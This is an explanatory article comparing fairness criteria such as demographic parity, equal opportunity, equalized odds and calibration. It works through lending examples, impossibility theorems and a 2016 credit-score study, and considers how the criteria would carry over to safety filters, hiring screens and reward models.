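# Equal Opportunity and Demographic Parity as Fairness Constraints: Which Costs Carry Over from Lending to AI

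## Decision rules, labels and the fairness criteria

A lender that decides by credit score chooses a cutoff and approves the applicants who score above it. If applicants come from two groups, such as two ethnic groups, and scores in one group run lower, a single cutoff will approve a smaller share of that group. It may also reject a larger share of the people in that group who would have repaid. Machine learning researchers have proposed formal conditions for such decisions, called fairness criteria or fairness constraints. Two of the most widely used are demographic parity, which requires the lender to approve the same share of each group, and equal opportunity, which requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

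Under either criterion, the lender usually gives up some profit, some borrowers may get loans they cannot repay, and somebody has to know which group each applicant belongs to. The best-known estimates come from American credit scores, where demographic parity costs lenders much more than equal opportunity. Outcomes are unusually easy to measure in lending because repayment and default go on record. People now want to apply the same criteria to content filters, hiring tools and the models that help to train chatbots. In these systems the "outcome" is often somebody's judgement, and a model in training can hit a numerical target in ways nobody intended, so the comparison from lending may not hold.

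### Rates and criteria

A decision rule is a procedure, usually learned from data, that selects or rejects each case. In most such rules, a model gives each case a score, here an estimate between 0 and 1 of the chance that the applicant will repay, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that the best possible rule is generally a threshold on the best possible score, and that the costs of the two kinds of mistake only determine where the threshold sits. The threshold is one half if making a bad loan costs as much as turning away a good customer, and higher if bad loans cost more.

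The model learns the scores from past cases with labels. A label is the recorded value of the outcome that the rule tries to predict, such as "repaid" or "defaulted" in the lender's files, and it may differ from the true outcome.

Take an invented lender with 100 applicants from each group and one threshold, 0.65, for everybody.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
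| Would repay, and approved | 64 | 30 |
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Would default, and approved | 6 | 10 |
| Approved in all | 70 | 40 |

These counts give four rates for each group. The base rate is the share of the group whose true outcome is positive, 80% in group 1 and 50% in group 2. The selection rate is the share that the rule selects, 70% and 40%. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the rule selects, 80% in group 1 (64 of 80) and 60% in group 2 (30 of 50). The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the rule selects, 30% (6 of 20) and 20% (10 of 50). A real lender could fill in only part of this table, because it can't observe whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

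In the formulas, D = 1 means that the rule selects the person, and Y = 1 means that the person is truly qualified. G is the person's group and R is their score. P(D = 1 | G = 1) is the probability that the rule selects someone in group 1.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, means equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = 1) = P(D = 1 | G = 2)

The invented lender fails demographic parity because it approves 70% of one group and 40% of the other. American employment practice has included a looser version, the four-fifths rule, since federal guidelines introduced it in 1978. Under this rule, an employer may face a discrimination claim if it hires from one group at less than four fifths of the rate for another. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) cites evidence that vendors of hiring software treat this rule of thumb as a hard constraint. The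 lender would fail the four-fifths rule too, since its lower approval rate is about 57% of the higher one.

Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced it in this form:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = 2)

Here the lender fails by 80% to 60%. The formula puts no condition at all on the people who would default. Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds one, so that true positive rates and false positive rates must both match:

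P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1

(Some papers abbreviate both criteria to "EO", which is a good reason to write them out.)

Calibration within groups is a condition on the scores, before anyone sets a threshold. In the definition of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, a score must match the actual share of positive outcomes among the people who receive it, in each group separately:

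P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and both groups g

If scores are calibrated, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 should repay, whichever group they come from. The invented lender's scores could be perfectly calibrated and still produce the table above. In that table, 91% of approved borrowers in group 1 repay and only 75% in group 2, but that can happen just because the approved applicants in group 1 sit further above the threshold. Calibration is also the criterion a developer is most likely to meet without trying. In the textbook chapter, a standard model trained on census data to predict income, with no fairness constraint, produces scores very close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when base rates differ, scores cannot in general have both calibration and balanced errors.

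### The argument for equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues argued for equal opportunity largely by criticizing demographic parity. They raised two objections to it, both of which they traced to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others.

One problem with demographic parity is that it does not guarantee fair treatment. A lender can choose applicants carefully in group 1 and at random in group 2, and still satisfy the formula if it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice, because a model with little training data on group 2 will do much the same. The textbook chapter gives the example of an employer whose carelessly chosen recruits perform worse, leaving their group with a bad track record that the employer created.

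The other objection concerns a lender with perfect foresight, who would approve 80 people in group 1 and 50 in group 2. This lender approves everyone who would repay and nobody who would default, so its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups. Demographic parity rules this out. To comply, the lender must turn away 30 people in group 1 who would repay, make 30 loans in group 2 that it knows will fail, or do some of each. Hardt and colleagues thought that the perfect rule "can hardly be considered discriminatory", since it matches what happens.

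Equal opportunity always allows a perfectly accurate rule, whatever the base rates, and is easier to satisfy the closer a rule comes to perfect accuracy. This gives lenders a reason to improve their predictions. An unconstrained lender that cannot tell good risks from bad in a small group may refuse most of the group, including creditworthy people. Under equal opportunity, it has to approve as large a share of the creditworthy applicants in that group as it does elsewhere. Because it cannot tell them from the bad risks, it approves bad risks too and loses money. The lender can recover that money by predicting better, whereas the applicants could not have improved its predictions themselves.

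Hardt and colleagues acknowledge a limit of their criterion. Like all the criteria above, it depends only on the joint statistics of decision (or score), outcome and group, and they constructed two situations in which those statistics are identical. In one, the best score uses a stand-in for group membership, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses the applicant's wealth, which actually determines the chance of repayment. The language case looks like profiling and the wealth case does not, at least on its face, but no test based on score, outcome and group can distinguish them. They differ in why the groups' outcomes diverge, and defenders of demographic parity start their argument from that difference.

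### The argument for demographic parity

Part of the case for demographic parity is practical. It needs no labels, so anyone who has a running system's decisions and the group memberships can check it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, point out that an auditor can confirm equalized odds on old data, but confirming it for new applicants requires their true outcomes, including those of the people refused. Banks are unlikely to lend to applicants who failed their risk assessment just to collect this data.

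Hardt and colleagues counted it as equal opportunity's chief merit that a perfect predictor always satisfies it. On Wachter and colleagues' view, this makes an unjust history the standard. They call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a classifier that reproduces its labels with zero error always satisfies it. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration all meet that description, as do 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review, but demographic parity does not. In their example of a hiring model, labels that record whom the firm hired before reflect the prejudices of past managers. If the labels instead record who passed probation, a hostile workplace may have caused some of the failures. A model that copies either set of labels exactly satisfies equal opportunity perfectly.

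How much this matters depends on why the base rates differ. Hertweck and colleagues use a lending example from Reuben Binns to separate two reasons. If the records show women repaying less often than men, one possible reason is measurement bias. Lenders may have been more lenient with men and overlooked their late payments, so that equally reliable women are wrongly labelled as worse borrowers. The other possibility is that women really do find it harder to repay because they are more often single parents. In that case the labels are correct, and any unfairness happened earlier, in what the paper calls "life's bias".

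The two explanations call for different arguments. With measurement bias, parity is easy to defend if the groups are actually equally reliable. Researchers call this assumption "We're All Equal", and *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) defines it as statistical independence between the true outcome and the group. A perfect predictor of the *true* outcome would then select both groups at the same rate, so the objection from perfect foresight would not apply. It applies in full under the opposite assumption, "What You See Is What You Get", in which the label equals the true outcome.

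In the single-parent case the label equals the truth and the extra defaults would be real, so the argument for parity has to be a moral one, that people should not be penalized for circumstances they did not choose. Hertweck and colleagues examine the natural rule of requiring parity exactly when the groups started with equal potential and injustice or mismeasurement then created a gap between them. They reject the rule in both directions, with a counterexample for each, and conclude that the injustice of a gap does not by itself settle whether to impose parity. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) is similarly cautious. It says parity deserves consideration where historical mistreatment explains the gap, but forcing it on a classifier that has too little information can itself treat people unfairly. Wachter and colleagues grant that parity in lending, applied blindly,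 could give loans to people who cannot repay them and leave a disadvantaged group with more bankruptcies.

Demographic parity therefore looks best where the labels are poor and being selected does not harm the person. Lending seldom meets either condition, which is one reason to be careful about applying conclusions about demographic parity from lending to AI.

### Where a constraint can enter

A developer can impose any of these criteria through the training data, the training objective or the model's finished scores. Changing the data, for instance by giving more weight to some groups' examples, works with almost any model, but Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that it can destroy patterns the model legitimately needs and offers few guarantees about lost accuracy. Ferrara credits the second method, adding a penalty for unfairness to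 the training objective, with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but it is tied to a particular kind of model. Gradient-based training also needs quantities that change smoothly, and a count of approvals moves in jumps, so developers usually substitute a smooth approximation called a surrogate constraint. Hardt and colleagues used the third method, adjusting the finished scores, by setting group-specific thresholds. The invented lender would lower the threshold for group 2 until it approved 40 of the group's 50 good borrowers, matching the 80% in group 1. Equal opportunity needs only one fixed threshold per group, whereas equalized odds generally requires deciding some mid-scoring applicants at random. Adjusting scores requires no retraining, but the lender must know each applicant's group at the moment of decision. Research has favoured the training objective. Benítez-Peña,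 Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, summarise a survey of 341 studies that counted 212 publications on methods of that kind, 123 on changes to the data and 56 on adjusted outputs.

### From loans to AI systems

None of the formulas involves money, so they apply to any system that sorts cases into selected and rejected, once someone defines the terms for that system. The table gives one possible set of definitions for each of three systems: a safety filter, which blocks harmful messages that people send to a chatbot; a hiring screen, which picks job applications for interview; and a reward model, which learns from people's preferences between answers and then scores a language model's answers during training.

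| Lending | Safety filter | Hiring screen | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A message | A job application | A candidate answer |
| Approve | Let it through | Invite to interview | Score it above a set level |
| Repay | Is in fact harmless | Would do the job well | Is in fact a good answer |
| Label: repaid or defaulted | A reviewer's verdict | A manager's rating, or passing probation | A rater's preference |
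| Two groups of borrowers | Messages in two dialects | Women and men | Answers to two groups of users |

The labels could also be assigned differently, which would change what equal opportunity requires. An engineer might well call a message "selected" when the filter blocks it and "qualified" when it is harmful. Equal opportunity then requires the filter to catch the same share of harmful messages in both dialects, but allows it to block harmless messages far more often in one dialect than in the other. Under the labels in the table, equal opportunity requires the filter to pass the same share of harmless messages in both dialects, while the share of harmful messages it catches can differ. The textbook chapter describes the same reversal in credit, where models that predict default often treat default as the "positive" outcome, and calls it a frequent source of confusion. Demographic parity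 is the same under either labeling, because equal pass rates mean equal block rates.

For the hiring screen, "qualified" is hard to define. "Would do the job well" could mean that an applicant would pass probation or that a manager would rate them highly. A rule can select equal shares of the women and men who meet the first definition and very unequal shares of those who meet the second.

With the reward model, even the meaning of "selected" has to be decided. Raters usually compare two answers to the same request, so one natural definition is that an answer is selected when it outscores the other. Under that definition, leaving ties aside, exactly half of each user group's answers are selected, and demographic parity holds automatically, however badly the model serves one of the groups. The model can fail parity only if "selected" means reaching a fixed score, as in the table. Equal opportunity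 also requires a decision about what makes an answer good, and if the developer has only the raters' preferences to go on, a good answer can only be defined as one the raters preferred.

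## Why the criteria conflict when groups differ

Most of the conflict between the fairness criteria follows from one line of arithmetic. Everyone a rule selects is either qualified or unqualified, so a group's selection rate s depends on its base rate p, its true positive rate t and its false positive rate f:

s = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Two hypothetical groups, A and B, have 1,000 people each. In A, 60% are qualified, and in B, 40% are. A rule selects 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in each group.

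| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified and selected | 480 | 320 |
| Unqualified | 400 | 600 |
| Unqualified and selected | 80 | 120 |
| Selected in all | 560 | 440 |
| Share of selected people who are qualified | 85.7% | 72.7% |

This rule satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it selects 56% of A and 44% of B because a smaller share of B is qualified. A person selected from B is also less likely to be qualified than one selected from A.

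### Where a selection gap comes from

Writing the identity for both groups and subtracting splits the gap in selection rates into three terms, as Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, prove:

s_A − s_B = p_A × (t_A − t_B) + (1 − p_A) × (f_A − f_B) + (p_A − p_B) × (t_B − f_B)

The first term comes from unequal treatment of qualified people, the second from unequal treatment of unqualified people, and the third from the difference in base rates. In the example, only the third term is nonzero, and it equals 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points.

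The lender in the previous section approved 70% of one group and 40% of the other. Differences in true positive rates accounted for 16 points of that 30-point gap, differences in false positive rates for 2, and differences in base rates for 12. The split depends partly on which role each group has in the formula. Swapping the groups gives 10, 5 and 15 points, so an auditor who reports such a split should say which version they used.

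The base-rate term contains the factor t − f, which measures how much more often the rule selects qualified people than unqualified ones. A rule that predicts well has a large t − f, so a given difference in base rates contributes more to the difference in selection rates.

### The three pairwise conflicts

Researchers who studied educational and employment tests already knew in the 1960s and 1970s that definitions of fairness could conflict, as Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*. The paper also gives short proofs that any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration conflict when base rates differ.

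The decomposition above proves the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. Equalized odds removes the two terms for unequal treatment and leaves (p_A − p_B) × (t − f), which demographic parity requires to be zero. Since the base rates differ, t must equal f, so the rule selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give the example of a bank that preselects mortgage applications from experienced workers, 33% of whom repay on time, and young workers, 10% of whom do. The bank can satisfy both criteria by picking 30% of the good risks and 30% of the bad risks in each group, but a lottery would do the same. The conflict remains even with perfect prediction, as the lender with perfect foresight showed. Bargh and colleagues point out that many legal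 frameworks rely on demographic parity, and they recommend checking the base rates before using it.

The same proof rules out a popular remedy, which is to train a model to remove information about group membership from the data in the hope that anything built on the result will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola show that if the stripped data satisfy both criteria, the data also carry no information about the outcome.

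The conflict between equalized odds and calibration became famous through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, and other defenders answered that a given score meant the same risk for both races. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no tool could meet both criteria unless it predicted perfectly or the base rates were equal.

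Let y be the average score of qualified people and x the average score of unqualified people. The balance condition in their theorem requires y to be the same in both groups, and x as well. Calibration adds that a group's average score must equal its base rate, because a calibrated score predicts as many qualified people as there really are. For groups A and B this gives two equations:

0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6

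0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.2 × (y − x) = 0.2, so y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person 0, which only a perfect predictor achieves. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions, including a useless score that gives everybody the base rate. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

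Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a version for yes-or-no decisions. It replaces calibration with predictive parity, which requires the share of selected people who are qualified, v, to be the same in both groups. The four quantities obey the equation

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

If v and t match across groups while p differs, f must also differ, unless the rule selects no qualified people or no unqualified people. For example, a lender so cautious that it never makes a bad loan could approve 80% of the good borrowers in both A and B. Chouldechova applied the equation to COMPAS records for 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, counting a high-risk rating as selection. In these records, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At the cutoffs under dispute, people rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate regardless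 of race, so some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable.

Demographic parity and calibration conflict even more directly. Calibration requires the average score to match each group's base rate, 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, while demographic parity, applied to scores, requires equal averages. Both can hold only if the base rates are equal. When they differ, even a perfect predictor fails parity. A useless score fails parity if it gives each group its own base rate, and fails calibration if it gives everyone the same number.

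### Criteria that can hold together

It would be easy to conclude that demographic parity and equal opportunity are incompatible as well, but they aren't. Equal opportunity constrains only the true positive rate, which leaves the false positive rates free to absorb the difference in base rates. Suppose a rule must select 50% of each group and 80% of the qualified people in each. Rearranging the identity gives the false positive rate it needs:

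f = (s − p × t)/(1 − p)

To satisfy both criteria, the rule must select 5% of unqualified people in A and 30% in B. It then selects 480 qualified and 20 unqualified people in A, and 320 qualified and 180 unqualified people in B. An unqualified person is six times as likely to be selected in B as in A, and 96% of the people selected in A are qualified, compared with 64% in B. If the rule approves loans, the 180 unqualified people selected in B will default.

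In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) systematically checked combinations of seven common criteria, each of which equates a single statistic across groups. They found that every pair is compatible for a wide range of base rates. Some sets of three are also compatible, but no set of four is. In their terms, equalized odds counts as two criteria, which is why adding demographic parity to it creates a conflict.

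Their result concerns which tables of counts are possible, but a lender's model may not be accurate enough to produce them. For example, it may not achieve a false positive rate of 5% in A. Suppose that any rule that selects 80% of the qualified people in either group must also select at least 20% of the unqualified. Group A's selection rate is then at least 56%. To match 56% in B while keeping the true positive rate at 80%, the rule has to select 40% of the unqualified people in B, 240 instead of 120. It could do this by lowering B's cutoff and then rejecting some of the people above it at random. Both criteria would then hold, but only because the rule made worse decisions in B than it could have.

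A rule can satisfy demographic parity and still be far from equal opportunity. Rivas and Frank construct an extreme case in which half of each group is qualified. The rule selects exactly the qualified people in one group and exactly the unqualified people in the other. Both groups have a selection rate of 50%, but their true positive rates differ by 100 percentage points. In their training experiments, a tighter limit on the parity gap reversed which sex had the higher true positive rate.

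Calibration can also coexist with a single equal error rate, at a price that few people would accept. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked with error rates for scores rather than decisions. The false positive rate of a score is the average score of unqualified people, and its false negative rate is the average amount by which qualified people fall short of 1. For calibrated scores, the base rate ties the two together:

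p × false negative rate = (1 − p) × false positive rate

Suppose the best available calibrated scores have a false negative rate of 20% in A and 30% in B. The equation then fixes the false positive rates at 30% and 20%. If B's scores can't be improved, equalizing the false negative rates requires making A's scores worse. Pleiss and colleagues describe a method that does this by withholding information. It gives a randomly chosen half of the people in A the group's base rate of 0.6 instead of their own scores. This raises A's false negative rate to 30%, matching B's, but it also raises A's false positive rate to 45%, so the gap in false positive rates grows from 10 points to 25.

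Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method meets both conditions with fewer errors, as long as nobody can improve the scores for the worse-served group. Only a perfect predictor can also meet a second equal-error condition. In their tests, the method lost little accuracy in predicting heart disease, where the two age groups started out almost equal on the chosen measure. In predicting income, it equalized the false negative rates of women and men but widened the gap in false positive rates. On COMPAS it was impossible, because matching the false positive rate of black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving them all the same number. For that case, they advised collecting better data on the group with more errors.

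*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) nevertheless combines calibration with equal error rates on COMPAS. It requires the score to be calibrated and the *decisions* based on it to have equal error rates, whereas the theorems above place both conditions on the same output.

For example, everyone the original rule selects could get a score of 0.857 in A and 0.727 in B, and everyone it rejects could get 0.273 in A and 0.143 in B. These scores are calibrated because they equal the share of qualified people in each set. A single cutoff of 0.5 for both groups then reproduces the rule, with its equal error rates. Calibration can be reconciled with demographic parity in the same way. If half of A scores 0.9 and half 0.3, while half of B scores 0.7 and half 0.1, both groups' scores can be calibrated, and a cutoff of 0.5 selects half of each group.

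The method can equalize error rates only if, in each group, the share of qualified people is at or above the cutoff among those selected and below it among those rejected. More informative data make this condition easier to meet. The scores may have to be coarser than the data allow, as they are here, and whoever builds them needs to know each person's group. Still, the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is narrower than the common summary that calibration and equal error rates cannot coexist. A lender that cares about error rates in its approvals may not need balanced scores.

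### Why no checklist certifies fairness

Matsui Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of criteria is enough to certify fairness, where each criterion compares the average of some quantity between two groups, such as the share of people above a cutoff. If the groups' data differ at all, the groups can match on every criterion an auditor tests and still differ on one the auditor did not test.

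Suppose the list contains the selection rates at cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.7. Both groups could have 30% of their members between those two scores, with A's members clustered near 0.7 and B's near 0.5. A cutoff of 0.6 would then show a gap that doesn't appear at either listed cutoff. If 0.6 were added to the list, the same problem could still occur within a smaller interval, such as 0.5 to 0.6. The general proof treats the difference between the groups' data as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion checks one direction, so any finite number of criteria leaves some directions in which the groups can differ undetected. This happens even when base rates are equal, so it is separate from the pairwise conflicts.

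The standard behind this theorem is very demanding because it requires the two groups to have identical data. Two groups of loan applicants might differ in their typical commute, and a criterion that detects this may not matter to anyone. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that the importance of a remaining difference depends on the application. A finite list of checks is also sometimes sufficient. If the data can take only a limited number of values, enough checks will cover them all, and someone who cares only about the averages of ten features can check those ten.

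Longer lists of criteria also help in practice. Matsui Smola and Smola counted how many well-chosen criteria it takes to check nine-tenths of the difference between the groups, measured as a squared distance. It took 2 on COMPAS, 12 on a standard census dataset with men and women as the groups, and 30 on Californian census data with white and non-white groups. An auditor can therefore rule out most of the difference between two groups, but not from a clean result on the two or three usual metrics alone.

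### What approximate satisfaction permits

Real audits tolerate small gaps, so it matters how quickly the conflicts fade once the criteria only have to hold roughly. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that scores which nearly satisfy calibration and balance must be nearly perfect, or come from groups with nearly equal base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola derived a simpler bound for demographic parity and equalized odds. For a yes-or-no decision, in each group,

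selection gap + error-rate gap ≥ base-rate gap × (t − f)

where the error-rate gap is the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. The original rule for A and B sits exactly on this bound, with a selection gap of 12 points and no error-rate gap. To bring the total down to 6 points, t − f would have to fall from 60 points to 30 or less. One way to do this is to apply the rule to a random half of the people and reject everyone else.

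Requiring exactly equal error rates while shrinking the selection gap greatly reduces accuracy when base rates are far apart. The original rule gets 20% of its decisions wrong. By another of their bounds, any rule for A and B with equalized odds and a selection gap of 4 points gets at least 40% wrong.

A standard looser than demographic parity can be met with far fewer errors. The original rule narrowly fails the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, because one group's selection rate (44%) is about 79% of the other's (56%). If it raised its false positive rate from 20% to 23% in both groups, it would pass and still satisfy equalized odds, but it would select 30 more unqualified people. So an employer does not necessarily have to choose between equal error rates and the four-fifths rule, even though demographic parity provably conflicts with equalized odds.

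Calibration behaves similarly. Suppose the base rates of A and B differ by 20 points, the scores are calibrated in both groups, and the groups' average scores differ by at most 5 points among qualified people and by at most 5 among unqualified people. The scores' average error can then be at most 25 points, compared with 48 if everyone were scored at their group's base rate. If the base rates differed by only 5 points, the same 5-point tolerance would not limit the error.

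### What the theorems assume

All these proofs treat the population as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, instead let people choose their behavior based on how the rule will treat them. For example, people may comply with a regulation more often when the fine is higher. The rule then partly determines the base rates. An institution could equalize the error rates and then adjust the rewards or penalties until both groups behave alike, which would remove the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity. But the same decision may then have to carry different consequences for different groups, such as a larger fine for one than for the other. Penn and Patty find many situations in which this isn't necessary, but their approach doesn't help where people cannot change the outcome that the rule predicts.

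The theorems also treat the labels as the truth. Kleinberg and colleagues say that their results hold for any set of labels, whatever their source. Measurement bias can therefore make the criteria conflict in the recorded data even if the two groups are equally reliable.

Making the recorded base rates equal can still leave a disparity that the usual metrics miss. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual metrics then indicated parity, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%. In these studies, researchers typically send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group.

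Even with a fixed population and true labels, the theorems do not measure the losses the conflict causes. The bounds above depend on the difference in base rates and on how well the rule predicts, and they count approving a bad loan and rejecting a good customer as equal errors. Researchers have to estimate the actual losses from data. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) did this for pretrial release decisions, again with records from Broward County, and found that the trade-off between fairness constraints and public safety can be large.

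## What each constraint costs a lender and its borrowers

The cost of a fairness constraint depends mostly on the people near the lender's cutoff: how many of them the constraint moves across it, and how likely they are to repay. An invented lender makes this easy to calculate. It earns 18 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses 82 on each default, so a loan to someone who repays with probability p brings in, on average,

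18p − 82(1 − p) = 100p − 82

The lender breaks even on loans to people with an 82% chance of repaying. Its credit score sorts applicants into four bands, and applicants in the same band have the same chance of repaying, whichever of the two groups they belong to.

| Chance of repaying | Average profit per loan | People in A | People in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 500 | 200 |
| 85% | 3 | 200 | 200 |
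| 60% | −22 | 200 | 300 |
| 30% | −52 | 100 | 300 |

Without a constraint, the lender approves the top two bands in both groups. It earns 7,100 from A and 3,200 from B, for a total of 10,300. It fails demographic parity because it approves 70% of A and 40% of B. It also fails equal opportunity because it approves 645 of the 795 people in A who would repay (81%) and 360 of the 630 in B (57%).

### The cheapest way to comply

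The least costly way for the lender to meet demographic parity is to lower A's approval rate to 40%, the same as B's. It refuses the 200 people in A's second band, who are worth 3 each, and 100 people in A's top band, who are worth 13 each. This reduces its profit by 1,900 to 8,400, or 82% of the maximum, and no other common approval rate yields more. Raising B's rate to 70% instead would cost 6,600 and leave a profit of 3,700, because the next 300 people in B have only a 60% chance of repaying and each loses the lender 22 on average.

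Under equal opportunity, the lender also cuts approvals in A, refusing all of the second band and about 22 people from the top band. This lowers A's true positive rate to B's 57%. The lender keeps about 9,417, or 91% of the maximum. Equal opportunity costs less than parity because it lets the lender approve a larger share of the group with the higher base rate, here about 48% of A and 40% of B.

Nobody in B gets an extra loan under either constraint. The lender complies by turning away 222 or 300 people in A, depending on the constraint, all of whom had at least an 85% chance of repaying. Closing a gap by treating the better-off group worse and helping nobody is called levelling down.

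The cheapest route changes when A is much bigger than B, because refusing good applicants in A then costs more.

| | A and B equal in size | A five times larger | A nine times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 10,300 | 38,700 | 67,100 |
| Share kept under equal opportunity | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| Share kept under demographic parity | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| Extra loans to B under equal opportunity | 0 | about 27 | about 252 |
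| Extra loans to B under demographic parity | 0 | 100 | 300 |

When A is five times larger, the lender lends to everyone in A's top band, still refuses A's second band, and makes up the difference with some loans to B. When A is nine times larger, the lender doesn't change its lending to A and accepts an overall loss on B. The percentages are nearly the same in the last two columns, but different people bear the cost. The 1,000 people in A who lose their loans in the middle column keep them in the last column, where all the extra loans go to people in B with a 60% chance of repaying, so two in five of them will default.

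### The 2016 credit-score study

The best-known figures come from a case study in the paper that introduced equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American TransUnion credit scores from 2003, taken from a Federal Reserve report to Congress. The scores ranged from 300 to 850. They compared Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black people, and counted someone as a defaulter if any of their accounts fell 90 days or more behind within the next 18 to 24 months.

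Hardt and colleagues calculated the maximum profit a hypothetical lender could earn under each of five rules, based on the distribution of scores in each group and how often people at each score defaulted. They assumed that the lender broke even at a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. At that score, 18% of people defaulted on some account and 82% did not, the same figures used in the four-band example, so a bad loan costs this lender about 4.6 times what a good one earns.

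| Rule | How the lender sets its cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Separately for each group, at the score where 82% of that group do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everybody, where 82% of all people do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Separately, so that the same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per group, with random approval between them, so that the same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
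| Demographic parity | Separately, so that the same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost 7.2% of the maximum profit, and demographic parity cost 30.2%, about four times as much. The race-blind rule cost almost nothing. Among people who would not default, however, black people were much less likely to qualify under that rule than white or Asian people, while under demographic parity they were more likely to qualify.

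Equalized odds adds only one requirement to equal opportunity, yet it costs well over twice as much, because the scores predicted default better for white people than for the other groups. Suppose that a lender approves 80% of good borrowers in each group, along with 20% of the bad borrowers in the well-predicted group and 40% in the badly predicted one. Equal opportunity permits this, but equalized odds requires the approval rates for bad borrowers to match too. The lender can't reduce the 40% to 20% without refusing more good borrowers, so it has to make worse decisions about the well-predicted group until the two groups match. In the words of Hardt and colleagues, it must classify everyone "as poorly as the hardest group". Lending also became more conservative under equalized odds, so good borrowers in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

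One small, badly predicted group can therefore worsen a lender's decisions about all its customers. Where the score works about equally well for both groups, the extra requirement costs the lender little. In the four-band example with equal groups, equalized odds would leave the lender about 9,305, compared with 9,417 under equal opportunity.

The main weakness of the study is its label. The data record whether a person defaulted on any account at all, and a lender cares whether they default on the loan it is about to make. At a score of 620, the default rate on any account was 18%, but on individual new loans it was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues knew this and chose the broader label because it illustrated the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity better. If a lender really did break even at 620 on new loans, it would break even at a repayment rate of 98%, and one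 default would wipe out the profit from 49 good loans. The groups might also differ by more or less in their defaults on new loans than in their defaults on any account. The study can't tell us what share of profit such a lender would keep. (The broad label does have one advantage, which is that it supplies an outcome even for people whom a particular lender would have refused.)

So 92.8% and 69.8% are good illustrations of how the constraints work on realistic score distributions, but not estimates of what a bank would lose.

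### Later estimates from lending

*One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found a much smaller figure. It used a sample of American credit records from 2000 to 2021 to compare people in low- and moderate-income areas with everybody else. An area counted as low- or moderate-income if its median income was below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area, or for the state if it was outside one. The paper assumed a lender that lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan.

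With one cutoff for everybody, this lender approved about 91% of good borrowers in better-off areas and 85% in lower-income areas. Meursault and colleagues lowered the cutoff only in the lower-income areas until the two approval rates matched. With the better of their two prediction models, closing the gap reduced profit by about 0.6%. The method of Hardt and colleagues would have been slightly more profitable because it also raises the cutoff a little in the better-off areas, but Meursault and colleagues chose theirs so that neither group would lose loans.

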